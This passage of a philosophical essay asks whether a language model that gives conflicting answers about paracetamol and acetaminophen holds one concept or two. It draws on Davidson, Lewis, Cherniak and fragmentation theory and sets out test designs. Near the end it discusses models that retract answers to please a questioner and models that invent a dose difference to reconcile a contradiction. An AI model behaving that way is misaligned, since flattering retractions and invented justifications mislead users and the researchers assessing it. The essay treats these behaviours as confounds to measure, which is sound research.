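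An interpreter can also ascribe an attitude other than belief. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A doctor may doubt that a patient has an infection but still accept that he does and prescribe for it. Beliefs are supposed to stay the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. If the model's two "no" answers express what it accepted in order to reassure a user, it could have one concept and no contradictory beliefs. To tell acceptance from belief, Friedman and Duede suggest changing the evidence and the practical stakes and seeing what the agent still treats as true.

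This freedom matters to anyone who uses coherence to decide whether a model has beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein on which an internal state counts as belief-like only if it is accurate, is coherent, works the same way across subjects and guides what the model does. Every model would meet the coherence condition if researchers could add concepts freely, but if they could never add any, the condition would wrongly exclude an agent like Pierre, whose beliefs are consistent as he understands them and who only lacks information.

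### Belief and meaning

A visitor points at a crow and says, "There's a raven." She may use the word "raven" as we do and have mistaken the bird, or she may use it for crows and be right. If we knew what she meant by the word, we could work out what she believes about the bird, and vice versa, but we have only her remark, which depends on both.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that all interpretation has this structure. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he considers how someone could understand a speaker from scratch, which he calls radical interpretation. The evidence has to be available to a person who doesn't know the language, so it can't include a detailed list of the speaker's beliefs. Davidson concludes that the interpreter must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together.

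He compares this to decision theory, which explains choices by what people expect and what they want. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. We can't tell which from one choice, but we can from many if we assume that they fit together as a rational person's would.

In interpretation, the corresponding assumption is charity, the policy of ascribing attitudes that make the agent largely rational. Lewis (1974), *Radical interpretation*, quotes Davidson as saying that we try to find the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by our own standards. Charity favours interpreting the visitor as using the word "raven" differently if she calls every crow she sees a raven, even from a few feet away, but as making a mistake if she does it once, at dusk.

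Extra concepts remove contradictions, but charity doesn't always favour them, because it also requires us to find the agent right about most things. The interpreter who posits four concepts of paracetamol has to ascribe two false beliefs, since under two of the concepts the model believes that the drug can't damage the liver. The interpreter who posits one concept and two slips ascribes only a true belief. The first interpreter must also suppose that the model hasn't realised that its four concepts are of the same drug, although its training text probably stated many times that the two names are synonyms.

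If we judge a model by our own standards, we also risk attributing our concepts to it when it has different ones. Friedman and Duede mention research on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers got very different results when they classified the squares as black or white than when they classified them by player, as "mine" or "yours". Someone who tried only the first classification might have concluded that the model represented the board badly. Similarly, a tester who assumes that the model classifies drugs as pharmacists do could mark answers wrong that are consistent under another classification.

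Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine, doubted that there was always a right answer for an interpreter to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example, in which a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Once she can recognise his words for yes and no, she finds that he agrees to "gavagai" when a rabbit is present but not when an owl is. She might translate the word as "rabbit", but an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so a second translator could choose "undetached rabbit part" instead. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation correct, which is a stronger claim than that the translators can't find out which one is.

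Perhaps there is also no fact about whether a model has four concepts or one concept and two errors. Nagasawa draws a similar conclusion about Pierre in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle* (2008). Following Davidson, he denies that we must ascribe a belief for every sentence a person sincerely assents to, and he holds that it is indeterminate whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. But four answers are far too few to show this about a model. Quine's two translators predict the same responses to "gavagai" however many they observe, whereas interpreters who count a model's concepts differently may disagree about what it will say next.

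### Lewis and Karl

In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis, another American philosopher, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind or language. The task is to work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis lists six principles that a solution should satisfy.

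- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, making allowances for his life so far.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his beliefs and desires fit a shared practice of speaking truthfully in his language.
- Generativity: a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
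- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

No principle requires us to know Karl's beliefs before his meanings, or the reverse. An interpreter with unlimited time could try every complete assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings, and keep whichever satisfied the six principles best. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones. He introduces the interpreter only to make that question vivid, and doesn't offer the search as a practical method.

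He also describes a way to extend Davidson's approach to the whole problem by successive approximation. The interpreter first uses charity to guess what Karl believes and wants. She uses this guess to exclude occasions when Karl has a reason to lie, then infers from his dispositions to speak which sentences he holds true. Next she revises her account of his beliefs and assigns meanings to his sentences, balancing charity against the need to keep the rules of meaning simple. She adjusts the desires she ascribes to him to explain his behaviour. If these changes affect her view of when he might be lying, she repeats the process until nothing changes.

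Lewis thinks this relies too much on what Karl says. He prefers to start with everything Karl does and the evidence Karl has had, and to work out what his words mean only after settling his beliefs and desires.

A yes-or-no test also relies entirely on what the model says. If the model ordered drugs for a clinic, the tester could see whether it withheld acetaminophen from a patient who had already taken the maximum dose of paracetamol. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives an example of evidence from actions involving language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and its behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning that goal. Actions won't always make the interpretation more coherent, because models sometimes act against what they say, for example by betting against their own estimates.

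Lewis's version of charity also gives the tester a reason to look at how the model learned. He says we should ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence. If the training text discussed liver damage only under the name "paracetamol" and never said that acetaminophen was the same drug, we could reasonably credit the model with two concepts and a gap in its knowledge, since a person who had read only that text might have the same gap. If the text connected the names thousands of times, we would need a special reason to think the model had missed the connection.

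Generativity seems to rule out a new concept for every prompt, because a language has unlimited sentences and we can't list a separate concept for each. But to use it this way, a tester would have to extend the principle from meanings to concepts. The principle concerns the conditions under which sentences are true, and "paracetamol" may refer to the same drug in every prompt even if the model thinks of the drug differently each time. There is a good case for extending it, because a model that can answer indefinitely many new questions about a drug presumably doesn't start from nothing each time.

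Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, makes a change that helps with this. We should look for a general scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states and works best across Karl's whole kind, including how its members might have been in other circumstances, rather than interpret Karl in isolation. He compares a calculator in which a certain hardware state normally stores a particular number in register 17. If a faulty calculator is in that state but the state doesn't do its usual job there, we would still say that the calculator has that number in the register, because of what the state does in calculators of that model.

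A scheme for interpreting a model has to cover prompts that nobody has used yet. An interpreter who posits four concepts for four prompts has no such scheme until she can say which concept the model would use in a fifth. She also doesn't have to add a concept to explain an odd answer, since a good scheme can have exceptions. But it isn't obvious what kind a language model belongs to for the purpose of interpretation. For example, if a hospital trains its own copy of a model, we could interpret the copy alongside the original or alone. Lewis accepts that if these choices lead to different attitudes and nothing settles which is right, the attitudes are indeterminate.

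Lewis's interpreter is a fiction because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that we can come much closer with AI systems, and proposes a computational version of the problem, which is to work out a system's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Evidence from inside the model therefore belongs in the data from the start. Even with a complete description of the computation, the interpreter still needs something like Lewis's principles to infer what the system believes about a drug.

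### One equation and two unknowns

The circle would be vicious if the tester's only support for the claim that the model is rational were the claim that it has two concepts, and the reverse. But two unknowns can depend on each other and still have a definite solution. If we know only that x + y = 10, we can't find either number without the other. If we also learn that x − y = 2, we can work out that x is 6 and y is 4 without knowing either first.

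A set of answers determines how many errors the tester must allow for a given division into concepts, but not which combination of concepts and errors is right. One way to choose between combinations is to assign a penalty a to each concept and a penalty b to each error, then pick the interpretation with the lowest total.

| Interpretation of the four answers | Concepts | Errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
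| One concept for everything | 1 | 2 | a + 2b |
| One concept for each name | 2 | 2 | 2a + 2b |
| One for prompts 1 and 4, another for 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 2a |
| One concept for each prompt | 4 | 0 | 4a |

As long as each concept adds a penalty, one concept for each prompt can never be the best option, because the third row is just as coherent and has a lower total penalty. One concept for each name can't be the best option either, because the extra concept doesn't remove any errors. This leaves a single concept and the odd pairing. The odd pairing has the lower total penalty if a is less than 2b, that is, if the penalty for a concept is less than the penalty for two errors.

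We can't tell from the four answers whether it does. The more heavily the tester penalizes errors, the more she is assuming that the model is rational and rarely contradicts itself, and the more concepts she will find. The ratio of b to a now expresses the assumption of rationality, and she still needs other evidence for it. Statistical model comparison offers principled ways to set these penalties, but it needs information about how often the model makes errors.

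Counting concepts is also a crude measure of simplicity. An interpreter who adopts the odd pairing has to explain why the model uses the same concept for a bare question about paracetamol and a question about acetaminophen after a headache. If we also counted the length of that explanation, the single-concept interpretation would more easily come out as the simpler one. But the length of an explanation depends on the terms we use to state it. If the model really did sort prompts this way, an explanation that is short in its categories might look long and arbitrary in ours.

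Predicting new answers gives the tester a less arbitrary check. Suppose she writes 20 more prompts about the drug and the liver, and the model says yes to 19 of them. An interpreter who gave the model one concept and the belief that the drug can damage the liver would have predicted yes every time and been wrong once. This interpreter had little reason to be confident after the first four answers, since she had counted two of them as errors, but now she has counted 3 errors in 24 answers. The interpreter who gives each prompt its own concept has 24 concepts and hasn't predicted anything, because she had to see each answer before she could say what the model believed under the new concept.

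If the model always says yes of paracetamol and no of acetaminophen, predictions can't distinguish two concepts from one concept with a stable quirk, because both lead to the same answers. Penalising every error would also mislead the tester. If she asks each question a hundred times, the quirk produces a hundred errors, and the total penalty will favour two concepts even if she penalises the extra concept heavily. She should penalise the quirk once, by an amount that depends on how common such quirks are, which she can't learn from these answers.

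Lewis distinguishes two ways a solution might fail to be unique. In the first, no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, and there are several ways to compromise. He finds it hard to deny that this happens. In the second, two different interpretations both satisfy every principle perfectly. Lewis refuses to believe that this happens, apart from differences in how we break sentences into parts. If someone proved that the known principles allowed it, he says, that would show we had not yet found all the principles.

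The four answers about paracetamol fall into the first group. If we ascribe one concept, the model contradicts itself or makes mistakes, and if we ascribe four, it has more concepts than it needs and the extra ones explain nothing else. If neither compromise were clearly better, Lewis would say that what the model believes is partly indeterminate. In the postscripts he suggests that we could then ascribe only the attitudes on which the best interpretations agree. If the tie were between four concepts and one concept with errors in answers 2 and 3, the tester could still say that the model expressed a true belief about the drug in answers 1 and 4.

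Whether she should accept that as the final answer depends on what she thinks beliefs are. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. They point out that this view allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and doesn't require consciousness. If interpretationism is true, and two interpretations explain all of a model's possible behaviour equally well, there may be nothing more to find out about how many concepts it has. Someone who thinks concepts are particular structures inside the model will say that one interpretation could still be right, and that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it.

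### Charity without a limit

A critic can object that charity makes irrationality impossible to detect. Whenever a model appears to contradict itself, a sufficiently charitable interpreter can remove the contradiction by ascribing another concept to the model. No answers could then count against the claim that the model is rational, and a test that relied on that claim would produce a new concept for every conflict.

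Davidson replies that we can make sense of irrationality only against a largely rational background. That background limits how far interpreters can go in explaining contradictions away, though it also seems to give them another reason to do so, which we might expect to help the critic.

Suppose a model gives 200 sensible answers about paracetamol and acetaminophen. It says that they are the same drug, gives the same maximum dose for both, and warns users not to take them together. Then, in one conversation, it says that acetaminophen can't damage the liver. An interpreter could keep the model consistent by saying that "acetaminophen" expressed a new concept in that answer. But she would have to treat that concept as unconnected to the other 200 answers, because if the model believed that the drug it was thinking of was paracetamol, the contradiction would return.

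It is then hard to say why the new concept is a concept of this drug. Davidson held that nobody can have a belief about a thing, true or false, without also having a great many true beliefs about it. Under the isolated concept, the model doesn't believe that the drug relieves pain, comes in tablets or has a maximum dose. It believes only that the thing can't damage the liver, which is true of many things. So the interpreter has made the model consistent by giving it a belief with no clear subject. Taking all 201 answers together, it is more charitable to say that the model has one concept and made a mistake.

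This argument also counts against interpreting the model as having a separate concept for each prompt, because each of those concepts would be isolated. But the argument depends on Davidson's view of what makes a belief about something. On a causal view of reference, the word "acetaminophen" refers to the drug because of how people have used the word, and a model trained on their writing might think about the drug even if it believed almost nothing about it. An isolated concept could then be clearly about something, and the objection to it would have to be that it explains too little.

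Davidson's reply also works only if most of the model's answers fit together. If the model had contradicted itself on half of the 200 questions, the interpreter would have no consistent set of answers against which to judge the last one a mistake. Davidson would take this as a reason to doubt that the model had any beliefs about the drug. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar doubt about language models, because the models' outputs change from one prompt to another. Cappelen and Dever argue instead that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to models, because we can see that models answer questions, and answering a question makes sense only as the act of something that has beliefs and intentions. But even if they are right, a model that says yes to a question in one conversation and no in the next has answered it both times,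 so we still have to work out which beliefs it has.

Davidson doesn't give a number for how much of the background has to be rational, and a model may be coherent in one area and not in another. A tester could have enough consistent answers about doses and brand names to be confident that the model is thinking about a single drug, but find its answers about the liver too unstable to tell what it believes there.

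## Is a weaker assumption of rationality enough?

The consistency test assumes that an agent would never both affirm and deny the same thought. Neither language models nor people meet this standard, so a tester might look for a weaker assumption that a real agent could satisfy. Philosophers offer at least three. The agent might correct some of its contradictions, it might be consistent in each situation without being consistent overall, or it might be the kind of thing that ought to be consistent.

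### Correcting some contradictions

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. At one extreme is a theory that requires no rationality, on which an agent believes whatever it would affirm. On this theory, an agent could hold any number of contradictory beliefs, and we couldn't use its beliefs to predict what it would do. At the other extreme is a theory that requires an agent to draw every useful conclusion from its beliefs and remove every inconsistency among them. Nobody could meet this standard. For generations, mathematicians have been unable to tell whether the axioms of number theory imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but we still say that they believe the axioms.

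Cherniak proposes a standard in between. An agent with beliefs must make some of the sound inferences that seem useful to it and eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise, but not necessarily all of either. It must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given its beliefs. Without this last requirement, a creature that behaved at random would probably qualify, given enough time, as believing anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly treats coherence in language models as a matter of degree, and requires only enough of it for talk of a model's beliefs to be useful.

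Minimal rationality is too weak an assumption for the test. A model that corrects 99 contradictions out of 100 is minimally rational, and its conflicting answers about paracetamol and acetaminophen may be the one contradiction it failed to correct. To infer that the model has two concepts, the tester has to know that a model with one concept would have corrected this particular contradiction.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could set a standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak's answer, which gives the tester some help, is that the agent's psychology sets it, because the agent finds some inferences easier than others and considers only some of its beliefs at any one time. Suppose someone is thinking both that her landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet and that she is playing the trumpet. She will almost certainly conclude that he will be angry. Missing that conclusion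 would be much less surprising if she had never put the two beliefs together.

The tester could argue that even a minimally rational agent would notice a contradiction as plain as affirming and denying one thought. But Cherniak holds agents to that standard only for beliefs that they consider together. People tend to recall different beliefs in different kinds of situation, which he calls compartmentalization, so they may never consider two conflicting beliefs together. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* he argues that we can't properly understand the rationality of an agent's actions without a theory of its memory. A model that answers a question about acetaminophen in a new conversation can't see what it said about paracetamol in the last one, so it has very little opportunity to notice a contradiction.

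The tester might try a slightly stronger assumption, that the model gets everything obvious right wherever it comes up. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this is much stronger than it looks. Let q(A) be an agent's degree of belief in a sentence A. If A entails B, the agent respects the entailment when q(A) ≤ q(B). Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next:

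> q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ)

The agent has respected the entailment from the proof's first line to its last, even if mathematicians took years to find the proof. So an agent with a single set of degrees of belief can't respect every obvious entailment without also respecting many that aren't obvious. Elga and Rayo avoid this problem by giving up the assumption that an agent has a single set.

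### One concept in two fragments

Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), describes how he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs couldn't all be true, but he never believed all three together. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One included his belief about the street's direction, another included his belief about the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind at once and decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

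Lewis was inclined to think that whatever follows logically from one fragment is true according to that fragment. If so, his beliefs implied in some situations that the railway ran east–west and in others that it ran north–south. Someone who questioned him in both kinds of situation could have found a stable conflict in his answers about the railway. But nothing in the story suggests that he had two concepts of it or took it for two railways. This is a counterexample to the test, since Lewis was rational by any ordinary standard.

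In some cases the fragments contradict each other directly. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Saying that both believe the man had a beard and also believe he hadn't would not tell us which of them will pick out a bearded man. Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table, which lists the information available to an agent in each kind of situation. In a later paper, they add a rule for rational action, under which an agent should do whatever has the highest expected value given the information available in its present situation. An agent could follow this rule every time and still contradict itself from one situation to the next.

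A critic might object that fragments are as easy to add as concepts, and that if we add one whenever two answers conflict, we only describe the conflict again. Elga and Rayo accept that an access table with a row for every occasion would explain nothing. They want the situations in the table to be narrow enough to account for what the agent does and broad enough to describe it systematically.

Another difficulty is that fragments and concepts may not be real alternatives. Suppose a model's access table has one row for questions that say "paracetamol" and another for questions that say "acetaminophen". A Fregean would describe the same model as thinking of the drug under two modes of presentation. Elga and Rayo regard modes of presentation as another way of recording when information is available, and they doubt that the difference matters theoretically. They also say that an access table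 does not specify the mechanism behind it. If the two descriptions differ in no other way, the tester has nothing more to find out about how many concepts the model has.

Lewis's example suggests that we can separate them by whether the subject can accept the conflicting claims together. Lewis believed each of his three claims but not their conjunction, because no single fragment of his beliefs contained all three. Pierre would readily say "Londres est jolie, but London is not pretty". Similarly, a coherent agent with two concepts of a drug can consider together the claims that paracetamol damages the liver and that acetaminophen doesn't, and still believe both. If the agent has only one concept and is transparent, it can keep both beliefs only as long as it doesn't consider them together. Evans's criterion is about attitudes that a subject can take at the same time, so asking a model about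 each claim in a separate conversation doesn't test whether it meets the criterion.

### Norms that a model can break

The weakest assumption is that the model ought to be consistent, whether or not it is. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational agents from arational things. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

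Their argument about language models starts from what makes a belief correct. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant isn't a mistake just because you aren't one, but believing it would be. So a model has beliefs only if some of its internal states are supposed to be true.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no such states. Its states are supposed to help it match the text, and how well they do this doesn't depend on whether they represent the world correctly. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that learned it perfectly might contradict itself too. People, by contrast, learn about a world that contains no contradictions.

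Most models that people use have had further training, in which human raters may reward them for truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think this can give a model's internal states the new function of being true. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a norm of consistency would then apply. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe is true, so the connection to truth may be too loose.

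They extend the argument to degrees of belief. A model's credence in p, its degree of belief that p is true, is the probability that it agrees when asked whether p, ignoring every reply that neither agrees nor disagrees:

> cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Here as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. Suppose this gives a model a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true claims as 1 and false ones as 0. The model scores 0.40 if p is true and 0.80 if it is false. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to one, it would score 0.32 or 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases. James Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more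 accurate whichever claims are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that if a model's states are supposed to be accurate, its credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

A tester can't use the formula to work out how many concepts a model has. If the values are 0.9 for the question about paracetamol and 0.2 for the one about acetaminophen, the model has either two credences in one proposition or one credence in each of two propositions. To apply the formula, the tester must already know which sentences express the same proposition.

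More importantly, a norm doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. The irrational person in Hofweber and colleagues' example is bound by a norm of consistency and has contradictory beliefs anyway. Knowing that a model ought not to affirm and deny the same thought gives a tester no reason to think that it hasn't. It also isn't clear how such a norm applies to an agent with fragmented beliefs. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* argues that we can keep a requirement of consistency without assuming a single unified set of beliefs. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, treats how to evaluate the rationality of fragmented believers as an open question.

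Hofweber and colleagues raise another problem, which seems not to arise for people. A model trained first on contradictory text and then to be truthful faces two requirements that can conflict. When it contradicts itself, it may have broken the norm of consistency, or it may have learned its data well. If text that says "paracetamol" came mostly from hospital guidelines and text that says "acetaminophen" came mostly from reassuring product pages, a model with one concept could reproduce what both say. To separate these causes, researchers need to control how coherent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report related work in which they trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text, and its probabilities appeared to track the incoherence of the data. They take this as largely favourable to the view that rational norms have some effect on models. It also gives testers a reason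 for caution, because a model like this will contradict itself wherever its sources do.

A norm can still be useful if the model responds to it. An agent that treats contradictions as mistakes should give up one of two claims when it sees that they contradict each other. Cherniak's stricter standard for beliefs considered together leads to the same prediction, as does Lewis's account of how he changed his mind about Nassau Street. None of the three assumptions lets the tester infer two concepts from conflicting answers alone, but each gives her a reason to show the model both answers together and see whether it gives one up.

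### Two follow-up questions

First, the tester can start a new conversation, tell the model that it has said that paracetamol can damage the liver and that acetaminophen can't, and ask whether both can be true. She must not mention that the two words name the same drug. Then, in another conversation, she can ask whether paracetamol is acetaminophen, or tell the model that it is, and repeat the original questions. The order matters because a model that has just read that the words name the same drug has a new reason to change its answers.

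| Explanation of the conflict | Shown both answers | Asked whether *a* is *b* | Told that *a* is *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two concepts, coherent | Stands by both | Says no or is unsure | Gives up one answer, then stays consistent |
| One fragmented concept | Gives up one answer | Says yes | Learns nothing new, though seeing both names may connect the fragments |
| One concept, random inconsistency | Gives up one answer, perhaps a different one each time | Usually says yes | Answers still vary between runs |
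| One concept, systematic inconsistency | Gives up one answer, but may repeat it when asked under that name again | Says yes | Conflict is likely to continue |

Fragmentation can also produce systematic inconsistency, but the last row is for other causes, such as a habit of reassuring anyone who says "acetaminophen". To tell fragmentation from these other causes, the tester can wait until the model has given up one of its answers, then ask further questions about the liver under each name. If the fragments have merged, the new answers should be consistent, whereas a habit may make them inconsistent again. Lewis stayed convinced that the street ran northeast–southwest, but a model that nobody retrains will go back to its old answers in the next conversation whatever the cause, so the tester has to ask these questions in the same conversation.

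The best evidence for two concepts would be that a model keeps both answers when it sees them together, and gives one up only when it learns that the names refer to the same thing. Its problem would then look like Pierre's, because resolving the conflict took new information rather than reflection. But an agent that isn't transparent could behave the same way with only one concept.

### A model that knows the names co-refer

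A model's training text probably connects the two names many times, so a tester who finds a conflict may also find that the model readily answers that they are the same drug. Its answers would then include three claims that can't all be true: *a* is *b*, *a* can damage the liver, and *b* can't.

Unlike Pierre, this model already has the information that would show it its mistake. No coherent agent could believe all three claims, however many concepts it had. This rules out the first row of the table and any argument that assumes the model is rational about this drug. But the model may be incoherent and still have two concepts. Suppose the woman from the lift has learned that her neighbour is the novelist. The next day a colleague asks whether anyone in her building has published a book, and she says no. She has two ways of thinking of one person and a belief that connects them, but she failed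 to use that belief. Similarly, a model might have a belief that its two concepts are of the same drug but fail to use it when answering a question about the liver.

We can't choose between one concept and two by asking which makes the model less irrational. If the model has one concept, it holds two directly contradictory beliefs, and if it has two, it has failed to draw a simple conclusion from its beliefs. On Cherniak's account, either lapse is easy to understand, even though the contradiction sounds worse, because the model never considers the relevant beliefs together when it answers in separate conversations.

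Putting the missing beliefs into the question helps a little. The tester could state that the two names refer to one drug and that an overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver, and then ask about acetaminophen. If the model still says that acetaminophen is harmless, it has failed an inference about as easy as the one about the landlord, and its answers on this subject are poor evidence of any concepts. If it answers correctly, the tester still can't tell whether it has one concept or two.

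The tester might learn more from a comparison. She tells the model an invented fact that no training text contains, for example that a certain clinic keeps its paracetamol in cupboard 4, and asks where the clinic keeps its acetaminophen. In half of the trials, she adds a reminder that they are the same drug. Unlike a model with one concept, a model with two needs this premise to answer, so the reminder should help it whenever it would otherwise fail to recall that the drugs are the same. If the reminder makes no difference, the tester has learned little, because a model with two concepts may recall the premise every time without help. Even an improvement could have another cause, such as the reminder ruling out the possibility that the clinic stocks two products.

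### Does a model notice a contradiction when it sees one?

Showing a model both answers works only if it can recognise a contradiction and will point it out. The clearest measurements are of contradictions the model didn't produce itself. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested four accurate models on tax problems that contained contradictory statements. When asked to check the inputs, the models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. When solving the problems, they declined to answer only 0–15% of the time, and usually gave the answer that would have been right without the conflicting statement. A general tendency to answer does not fully explain this, since the models often declined when a necessary fact was missing.

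*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap in models instructed to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses, but they did so in only 22% of ordinary responses. In another 36% of ordinary responses, they mentioned some tension without saying that the instructions were incompatible.

A tester therefore has to ask the model directly whether both answers can be true. If she only puts both questions in one conversation and the model doesn't correct itself, it may have two concepts, or it may have seen the contradiction and carried on. Even when asked directly, a model with one concept may miss the contradiction. Suppose such a model stands by both answers 20% of the time, about the rate at which the models in the tax study missed contradictions, and a coherent model with two concepts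 does so 90% of the time. Standing by both is then 4.5 times as likely with two concepts as with one. The real ratio may be higher, because a yes and a no about one drug are easier to compare than the statements in a tax problem.

She also needs a rule for what counts as giving up an answer. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how models reason towards explanations, counts a contradiction as unresolved only if the model never later acknowledges or resolves it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) looks for an explicit statement that the first answer doesn't satisfy the question, and has the judge ignore whether that answer was correct. Both rules would help here, because a model that silently switches its answer hasn't shown that it noticed a conflict, and a model that does recognise one can still give up the correct answer.

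### Retracting to please

A model may retract an answer because it takes the tester's question as a sign that she is dissatisfied. Suppose such a model retracts its answer 70% of the time regardless of what it believes, and otherwise behaves as in the last example.

| | Two concepts, coherent | One concept | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retracts, no habit | 10% | 80% | 8 to 1 for one concept |
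| Retracts, with habit | 73% | 94% | 1.3 to 1 for one concept |
| Stands by both, no habit | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 for two concepts |
| Stands by both, with habit | 27% | 6% | 4.5 to 1 for two concepts |

The habit makes a retraction almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from a model that stands by both answers. If a model instead defends whatever it has said, standing by both answers is almost worthless as evidence, but a retraction still counts. The tester can measure both habits with pairs of answers that don't conflict, such as that ibuprofen often irritates the stomach and that paracetamol usually doesn't. If the model retracts one of these when she asks whether both can be true, its retractions about the liver mean little. She could also attribute the two answers to strangers, so that the model isn't judging its own answers.

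A model might also please the tester by inventing a difference. If the tester asks how its answers can both be true, it might say that acetaminophen tablets contain a smaller dose, as if it had always distinguished the two drugs. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives models the task of explaining how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. People also revise their beliefs to explain inconsistencies. In one experiment in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), 62 participants explained inconsistencies about everyday events, mostly by giving up or modifying a general rule and keeping the particular facts. So an explanation that reconciles the answers isn't enough to show that the model already had two concepts. The tester can check whether the model gives the same explanation in other runs, and whether the supposed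 difference in dose affects its answers to questions asked before anyone pointed out the conflict.

### Coherence that comes from the context

Showing a model both answers may also create the agreement that the tester hopes to discover. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) stored a model's answers, then asked each question again with the most relevant of its other answers added. In one example, the model first got 4 of 10 questions about swallows wrong, and said that a swallow was both a bird and a mammal. Seeing its other answers fixed two of the errors. A separate program that looked for answers that clashed with the rest then reversed one more. The final answers were more consistent, but some of that consistency came from the program and some from the added text. According to the paper, new answers can also introduce new errors.

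A tester can find out how much a model relies on the text in its context by making up the record of its earlier answer. Regardless of the model's real answer, she tells it in some trials that it said acetaminophen can damage the liver, and in others that it said acetaminophen can't. If the model agrees with whichever answer she shows it, she can't infer from its consistency what it believed beforehand.

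Smolin and Wilder use a method that would let the tester provide a shared context without showing the model either answer. They let a model reason, then branch it into several copies that continue from the same reasoning, and measure each copy's beliefs independently. The tester could have a model think about common painkillers, then ask one copy about paracetamol and another about acetaminophen. If the copies agree more often than separate conversations do, the agreement can't be due to one copy seeing the other's answer. She would still have to read the shared reasoning. If the model wrote there that the two names refer to one drug, or that this drug can damage the liver, it has in effect already answered her follow-up question.

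## Can a model's inconsistency be measured first and then allowed for?

A tester who can't assume that a model is consistent can measure how inconsistent it is and allow for that. She asks the model a question about paracetamol, then asks it again in a new conversation with different wording. If the answers conflict, a change of name can't be the reason. She then repeats the comparison, changing the name as well as the wording. If the model has one concept of the drug and the name makes no other difference, conflicts should be about equally common in both comparisons. If changing the name adds conflicts, a second concept is one possible explanation.

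The wording has to change in both comparisons. If she repeated the paracetamol question word for word in the first but reworded it for acetaminophen in the second, she would have changed both the drug's name and the wording in the second, and rewording alone can cause conflicts.

Suppose she tests two models with 400 pairs of yes-or-no questions in each condition. Half of the same-name pairs use "paracetamol" and half use "acetaminophen".

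| Model | Pairs | Conflicts | Rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models | Same name, new wording | 48 of 400 | 12% | 1.6 points |
| Model A | New name, new wording | 56 of 400 | 14% | 1.7 points |
| Model B | New name, new wording | 164 of 400 | 41% | 2.5 points |

The standard error of a rate r from n pairs is √[r(1 − r)/n]. To get the standard error of the difference between two rates, she adds their squared standard errors and takes the square root. For model A this gives:

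> √(0.12 × 0.88/400 + 0.14 × 0.86/400) ≈ 0.024

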